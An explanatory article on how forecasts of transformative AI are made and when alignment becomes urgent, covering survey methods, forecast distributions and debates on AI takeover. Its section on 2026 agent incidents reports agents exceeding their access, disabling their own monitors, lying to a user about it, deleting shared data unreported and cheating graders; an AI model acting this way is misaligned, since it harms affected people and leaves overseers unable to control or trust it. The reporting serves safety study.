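# How Forecasts of Transformative AI Are Made, and When Alignment Becomes Urgent

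## What an AI timeline is and where the figure of thirty years comes from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some look at how long comparable technologies took to arrive, and some extrapolate trends in computing power or in the performance of AI systems. Around 2020, several of the best-known timelines centred on roughly 2050, about thirty years ahead. The earliest estimates have since moved much earlier, and in December 2026 central estimates range from 2027 to about 2050 or later.

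People who work on AI safety care about the forecast date because it is in effect the deadline for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A misaligned system may be highly competent and still pursue a goal nobody asked for. In a weak system this is mostly a nuisance, because developers can notice the fault and retrain the system. But they may not get a second attempt with a system that can do AI research unaided or resist correction, so they need a working solution before such a system exists.

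In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the sooner transformative AI might arrive, the more it matters to think today about how to make the change go well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They think companies are not on track to align such a system and conclude that an industry-wide pause is urgent. A reader who expects the same system in 2060 could accept most of that reasoning and still think there is time to build a research field first.

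### What the forecasts date

An AI "timeline" can mean the time until any of several events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of these events: AI gains a particular capability, AI has some effect in the physical world, AI takes over AI research, human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. Most published forecasts concern capability or economic effect, and four terms recur.

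Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used the term in *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra quantified the change as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. The world economy now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. After transformative AI, it would double every two and a half years, or grow about 32% a year. Because the definition is based on AI's effect on the world, no test of an AI system could show whether transformative AI has arrived.

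Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most mental work, but forecasters differ on the details. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gives an unusually exact definition. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

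The other two terms come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when the same holds for every occupation. For both, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable once someone could build a machine to do it, even if no employer buys one.

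A single task can put these milestones years apart. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, and the combined answer gave even odds within 17 years, by around 2040. Suppose AI first manages this in 2040, but a company starts selling a cheap system in 2032 that beats nearly all professionals at desk work. AGI then arrives in 2032 on the panel's definition, which doesn't require physical work. HLMI can't arrive before 2040, because "every task" includes the wiring, and neither can FAOL, because electrician is an occupation. Transformative AI could arrive before or after 2040. Growth might take off soon after 2032 if automated research is enough to drive it, or it might not take off until machines can do manual work. Two people who expect the same events could therefore answer "2032" and "2040" because they have different milestones in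 mind.

The gaps can be wide even within mental work. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four and 75% that it is under ten.

Terms like AGI also become harder to apply as the event gets closer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley and use it to plan their climb, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered it. An article in *Nature* has already argued that current frontier AI counts as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but grants that the matter is debatable.

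### How to read a forecast

A full forecast divides 100% of the probability among all the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. A single year leaves out most of this information. Here is an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
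| 2030 | 9% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 40% |
| 2032 | 5% | 45% |
| 2033 | 5% | 50% |
| 2034–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029, but this forecaster sees only a 24% chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The median, where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is the end of 2033. The forecaster's 80% interval runs from the 10% point in 2028 to the 90% point at the end of 2060. The distribution is lopsided because AI cannot arrive earlier than now but can always take longer than expected, so the mode comes well before the median.

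Real forecasts have a long tail of later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is well known for expecting advanced AI soon. Forethought reports his early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for the "automated coder", the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, about two and a half years after his 10% point of June 2027 and more than forty years before his 90% point of October 2070.

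Several newspapers have confused a forecast's mode, its most likely year, with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. A later note explains that 2027 was the group's most likely year at the time and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new medians, the newspapers compared these with the old mode and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, but measuring from 2027 makes the shift look about a year bigger than it was.

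Many forecasts are also conditional, though headlines tend to leave out the condition. The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Cotra's 2020 report did not model outside events that halt AI research. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) objected to that kind of omission, arguing that if regulation held AI back by twenty years, such forecasts would have left out the factor that mattered most. A conditional forecast should not be read as a plain prediction, but it is still useful to somebody deciding whether to slow AI down, since it estimates what happens if nobody does.

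The condition attached to a forecast sometimes moves its median by years. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80%. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%. They also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 under the same condition, which works out at 60% unconditionally, so their unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions, but it shows that quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts' forecast seem earlier than it was.

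### Computing power as a yardstick

Several forecasting methods measure progress in computing power instead of calendar time. Developers train a modern AI model through a vast amount of trial and error, in which the model makes a guess, compares it with the right answer and adjusts itself slightly. Larger models and more attempts need more arithmetic. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform around 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If all of them could have worked at full speed on a single job, they would have finished GPT-3's training in 75 seconds.

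Progress comes not only from more computation but also from researchers finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published a standard example in 2020, which also comes up in the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. They found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A developer in 2019 with ten times the hardware of 2012 therefore had 440 times the effective compute for this task.

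The measure is convenient but somewhat shaky. It treats better algorithms as a multiplier that applies equally to small and large models, whereas Erdil argues that most important innovations work only at large scale. Cotra also worried that progress in image classification may overstate progress toward a transformative system, because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many groups were trying to beat.

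### Long and short forecasts side by side

The table shows four forecasts whose medians were twenty to thirty years away when they were made, and two shorter forecasts from November 2026. The longer ones come from a model of the computing power that training would need (Cotra), a survey, an expert panel and an economic argument (Erdil). The shorter ones rely on recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

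| Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 2020, Cotra | about 2050 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2047 |
| Full automation of remote work | April 2025, Erdil | about 2045 |
| AGI (panel's definition, if before 2100) | April–May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026, Lifland and colleagues | 2027 |
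| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026, Mowshowitz | 2028 (implied) |

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He does not state a median, but together these estimates suggest 2028.

Cotra's row is the clearest source of the thirty-year figure. Kokotajlo's forecasts in early 2020 also imply a median of about 2050, while Lifland's 2021 forecast and the 2022 researcher survey's forecast for HLMI both gave 2060. These estimates are not all independent. Lifland described his 2060 figure as roughly Karnofsky's view, and Karnofsky called Cotra's report the most informative forecast available (though he summarised its median as about 2055). The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Forethought cites, also recalls that "long timelines" used to mean no sign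 of AGI within the next thirty years, so that work on controlling it seemed premature. A figure like this quickly becomes outdated. Cotra had already moved to about 2040 by 2022, and somebody who says "thirty years" in December 2026 means 2056, which is later than every median in the table.

The rows date different events, so a gap between two dates is not necessarily a disagreement. HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The panel's AGI excludes physical work but has to be affordable, and the panel was asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists. A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel at only one occupation. The choice of term matters a great deal even within one survey. The researchers who gave 2047 for every task gave 2116 for every occupation, a gap that Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain.

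Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Erdil expects a similar event in about 2045, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. These forecasters disagree about timing as well as definitions, although they had different evidence. Erdil wrote in April 2025, and the panel answered in the spring of 2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote days after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They cite that estimate as the biggest single reason they changed their view.

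## Which AI abilities would make alignment urgent

Most AI timelines give a date for AGI or for full automation, but alignment could become urgent well before either. An AI system that lacks the manual skills HLMI requires could still mislead its developers, take over AI research or help a political faction win power. Alignment could also become urgent only after AGI, if the first AGI does what its developers intend and the danger comes from a more capable system built later.

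There are four main candidates for the deadline for solving alignment: AI systems start to pursue goals their users did not set, AI systems do most AI research, people lose the ability to change course, and AI visibly transforms the economy. AI agents already pursue unintended goals in a mild form. The other three events could come in any order.

### Four possible deadlines

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. When an agent pursues a goal its user did not set, people may see it take actions that nobody authorised, cheat on a test or misreport what it did. Such behaviour doesn't take much ability, which is why it came first. In a more serious version, a system would hide its goals until it could resist correction. That could come years later, and people might see no sign of it until the system acted.

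If AI systems took over most AI research, the signs would appear mainly inside AI companies. Staff would stop writing code and choosing experiments, and the time between new models would shrink. Outsiders would find out only if a company told them or let somebody in, as Anthropic did with METR before METR's November 2026 estimate. Mowshowitz thinks research will reach a stage where people are less and less involved and each advance speeds up the next, though he doesn't expect a single identifiable moment when this begins. Developers would then have less time to find a fault in one model before relying on it to build another. AI could take over most AI research before the wider economy changes much, because software research doesn't need robots or millions of customers. It could also do so after people had lost control in some other way.

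The point of no return is the day after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that this is the date to forecast, because it could come years before an AI is visibly in charge. He gave three examples:

- A company has a superhuman system safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, competitors are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
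- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that neither companies nor governments can take the risk seriously.

Only the contained superhuman system would count as AGI. In the other two cases, an observer might notice nothing special that day. Kokotajlo grants that the "point" is a simplification, because people might lose influence gradually over several years and the loss may have already begun. Mowshowitz still finds the concept useful and thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could pass the point during 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warned in November 2026 that AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

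Economic transformation would be the easiest event to observe, because it would show up in official growth figures. But growth could lag far behind ability. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AI will take under three years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take under ten. In that time companies have to release the system, adapt it to particular jobs and satisfy regulators. Growth could still come before the other events if AI becomes very useful while it is too weak to do research unaided or to threaten human control.

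### The case against using growth as the yardstick

The fullest argument that people could lose control before the economy speeds up comes from Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was responding partly to the claim that transformative AI can't be less than five years away, because AI would otherwise be raising world GDP already. In his view, faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but possibly from different advances and after different delays:

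- Date of faster growth = date when AI gains the abilities that growth needs + time to put them to use
- Date of no return = date when AI gains the abilities that could end human control + time for them to take effect

Suppose that in 2029 AI gains the abilities needed to speed up economic growth, but companies take eight years to put them to use, so growth takes off in 2037. Suppose also that in 2031 AI gains abilities that could end human control, and that these take effect two years later. The point of no return would then come in 2033, four years before growth took off, even though the economically useful abilities came first.

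Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect something like this. AI has to be cheaper than workers to automate a large share of jobs, whereas a single system advising a political faction could be worth paying a million dollars a day for. Growth also requires new products, factories and chip plants, and established firms slow it down. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI may not need to conquer anything if it can convince the authorities that the safety method used on it worked, which many respected people would probably be saying anyway.

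Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear whose culture would shape the world. But world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, questioned the dates. World population grew by 0.18% a year in the period up to 1700 and by 0.41% a year from then until 1820, so growth was arguably already speeding up. The commenter also preferred figures for individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced country would be a better measure than world growth, but thought most of his argument still held. He also warned against relying heavily on this kind of analogy, which is loose because it compares states with each other and not people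 with machines.

A stronger objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take control, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that growth might not speed up until AI has automated about 30% of human tasks, and that these could easily include the tasks needed for a takeover. This is plausible, but he has no evidence about which tasks would be automated first, and he accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up. So normal growth figures are not much reassurance, but his argument doesn't show that loss of control will come before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a better indicator than GDP.

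### Would institutions and physical limits give a warning?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI could slip out of control unnoticed. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he points out that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly in check. He sees no reason for the same methods to fail with AI unless there is a "foom", in which one small team's system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours to months. This would require one team to pull far ahead of everyone else, including teams with similar AI. Very smart machines, or even much faster progress across the whole world, would not be enough.

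Kokotajlo's examples partly answer Hanson, because two of them don't require foom. In one, profitable AI creates too much opposition to slowing down, and in the other, persuasion tools wreck public debate. Both involve a failure of politics. Hanson could reply that societies have dealt with powerful industries and propaganda before. He and Kokotajlo disagree about how well institutions cope with gradual pressure, and a forecast of AI abilities can't settle that.

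Even without a foom, the length of the warning depends on how quickly AI improves once it starts to matter. In a framework published by Open Philanthropy, the more important question about the speed of AI progress is how long it will take to get from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. Governments will have time to react if this takes ten years, but in ten months they may not even finish collecting statistics on the impact of the earlier AI.

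Physical limits would slow an AI that needed robots, factories or more chips, and people might well notice it trying to get them. The same limits would delay economic growth. They would give people useful warning only if the AI needed physical resources before people lost the ability to change course, and an AI that worked through persuasion might not need them that early.

People also have to notice a warning in time. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around internal controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own systems had misbehaved. These companies employ people to look for such signs, so it seems optimistic to expect society as a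 whole to react faster.

### Was it too early to work on alignment?

For most of the 2010s, the main argument against alignment research was that it was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him making the same comparison a year later: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

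Ng's argument has three premises:

- Dangerous AI is hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away.
- Human-level AI will need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015.
- A problem this distant offers nothing to work on productively today.

He based his claim about algorithms on machine translation. Translation systems had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime but were still much worse than human translators, so he concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

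Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a 2019 reply, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first premise is true. The right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. Russell also rejects the comparison with Mars, because nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He suggests a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

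The asteroid example doesn't refute Ng's third premise, since engineers know what an asteroid is and can start designing ways to deflect it. Russell replies to that premise that AI researchers already know of one basic fault in how they build machines. They give machines a fixed objective to pursue, but people cannot write down everything they care about in such an objective. Researchers can work on that fault now if later systems will share it, but Ng's objection has some force if those systems are built in an entirely different way.

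Hanson made a more careful case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of attention. But he argued that people will know more later, and will have more resources to use then if they save them now, so anyone who wants to start early has to show why AI is an exception. He compared starting early to people in the year 1000 trying to build a research field for nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it, and that AI was at least a century away.

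The urgency of alignment depends heavily on how "lumpy" AI progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few big jumps or many small steps. Hanson illustrates this with an average wait of two centuries. If AI arrives in one jump at a random time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year and about 14% over thirty years, which would be a good reason to start early. If progress is smooth, the wait might vary by only 10%, from 180 to 220 years, and the chance within thirty years is close to zero. Hanson expects fairly smooth progress because most innovation consists of small improvements. The best locomotives, for instance, improved fairly steadily from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain.

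Critics have disputed both the analogy and the idea that nothing important is being decided yet. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people in 1500 could have done little to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations, but denies that people today are in the same position. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* agrees that there will be even more safety work to do once developers know what they are building. But it argues that some of the most important decisions are already being made, because today's research helps determine which kind of AGI developers will build, and some designs will be much harder to make safe than others.

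The premises about distance are outdated. Hundreds of years is now far outside the range of published central estimates, and Hanson's century is well beyond most of them. Hanson could say in 2019 that experienced AI researchers uniformly thought they were not close, but that was no longer true by December 2026. He wanted researchers to wait until the need was near and they had concrete systems to study. That rule is still reasonable, but it now supports starting, since researchers have plenty of concrete systems to study.

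### What AI agents did in 2026

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that, by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents doing things nobody had authorised. In one case an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another it spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Both agents' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and both went ahead. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

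In two incidents in October, OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring. One switched off security alerts because it applied an unrelated instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitor while copying code and then falsely told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

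Which of those two explanations is right matters a great deal for alignment. An overzealous agent still has roughly the goal its user gave it, and developers may be able to fix its behavior with clearer instructions and better training. An agent that tends to evade monitoring could become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, because it would get better at evading. The published cases fit either explanation, but they do show that agents can weaken the systems meant to catch them, even when no one has proven that the agents have goals of their own.

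Training may be part of the cause. Developers often use automated graders to score a model's work. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, explains that when a grader misses cheating, it still rewards the model, which makes the model more likely to cheat the same way again. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct. Anthropic also found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

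In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A collection of incidents can't show this. The tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives the results for eight of the 20 models.

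| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Encouragingly, the models that cheat least are also among the most capable, so cheating doesn't inevitably come with ability. But even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating when agents do many tasks. If each run is independent, an agent with a 0.8% rate has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 such tasks, and one with a 4.1% rate has about a 98% chance.

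The implications for more capable systems are less clear. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that the same tendency will cause more harm where the stakes are higher. That is a reasonable worry about the models at the bottom of the table. The inference that a model which rarely cheats on small tasks is safe with large ones is much weaker, because large tasks may offer opportunities that the tests don't contain. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in simulated cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. These results don't conflict, because the models and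 tests differ, but neither gives a trend that anyone could safely extend to a superhuman AI researcher.

So far, developers have been able to correct the systems they catch misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Hanson would recognise this as learning from concrete systems, and it is a good way to fix faults as long as the model can't prevent the pause.

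## Asking experts: surveys, panels and the effect of wording

The sooner AI systems can resist correction, the fewer chances developers will have to find and fix faults. One way to forecast when this will happen is to ask experts. The two best-known efforts are a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and a standing panel at the Forecasting Research Institute. Both have produced central dates around 2050, but in the AI Impacts surveys, changing a question's wording can move the date by decades.

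### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. For the third survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The team offered each respondent $50, after a pilot study that offered payment in half the invitations.

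To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to only a random subset of participants. The question about HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) was answered by 1,714 people, and another 774 answered the question about FAOL (machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers).

Each respondent saw one of two question formats. With fixed probabilities, they estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. With fixed years, they estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers to both, and the table shows some of the medians.

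| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People give later dates when the years are fixed, even though both formats ask for three points on the same curve and so should agree. For HLMI, the typical respondent reached a 50% chance after 40 years in the fixed-years format and after 20 in the other. When Grace and colleagues pooled the answers to each format separately, they got 34 years (2057) for fixed years and 17 years (2040) for the other format. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

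Getting from thousands of such answers to a single year takes three more steps:

1. Plot a respondent's three answers as points on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side.
2. Find the gamma curve that passes closest to the three points. Gamma curves are a standard family of lopsided curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%, with no last possible date.
3. For each calendar year, take the average height of all the respondents' curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

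If Fᵢ(t) is the probability of arrival by year t on respondent i's curve, the pooled forecast from n respondents is F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n. The headline date is the year t at which F(t) = 0.5.

A gamma curve can closely fit the middle answers for HLMI in the fixed-probability format, which were 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. The curve reaches those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years. It can't fit every respondent's answers this well, because two numbers fix its shape, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%.

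The averaging in the last step matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 95%. The average is 40%, twice the middle researcher's answer, because one very confident person pulls it up. The survey's headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%, which can be quite far from the median researcher's own date.

### What researchers answered

The table gives the headline dates from the first three surveys.

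| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. Researchers probably changed their minds because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinions.

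It is less clear what researchers had changed their minds about. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even allowing for that, they changed much less than the forecast for HLMI, where the expected wait fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. A date for "every task" seems to depend partly on a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

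AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and published the report in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 survey. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The 2023 survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL are still the ones usually quoted. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, still used 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey, although that figure reflects opinions from autumn 2023.

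### Why tasks and occupations differ by seventy years

Researchers put FAOL about seventy years after HLMI. But an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too, and FAOL should come before HLMI or at about the same time. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, although no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

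The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts also appears in the raw answers, so the way AI Impacts fits and pools the curves doesn't explain it. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations without settling on one.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if they thought such disruption was extremely likely. The typical respondent to the HLMI question gave a 50% chance within 40 years, while the typical respondent to the FAOL question gave only a 10% chance within 50. If both groups had the same event in mind, the second group must have thought that disruption would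 prevent it in at least four cases out of five.

The survey provides some evidence against another possible explanation, that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before the FAOL question, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, management, and the arts and media came next. Of these, only healthcare involves much manual work.

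The same exercise may have caused part of the gap. Respondents to the FAOL question had just considered when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then picked an especially difficult job, often one like their own. People who answered the HLMI question saw no such list. Anyone asked about "every task" should think of the hardest one, but many people probably don't unless prompted. AI Impacts could test this by showing respondents the same examples before asking the HLMI question.

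Respondents may also have misread the question as being about when employers would replace all human workers, although the instructions ruled this out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. If people who review AGI forecasts can misread the question, a researcher hurrying through the survey could too.

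This doesn't show that 2047 is a better forecast than 2116. Thinking through difficult examples could make a forecast more realistic, or it could make people overrate the obstacles they have just listed. People who cite the survey mostly avoid the problem by quoting only one date, and Adamczewski finds that the HLMI result has had far more coverage.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. He gives them equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. He also replaces the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points, and he pools the curves by taking the median probability for each year, whereas AI Impacts took the mean.

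| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
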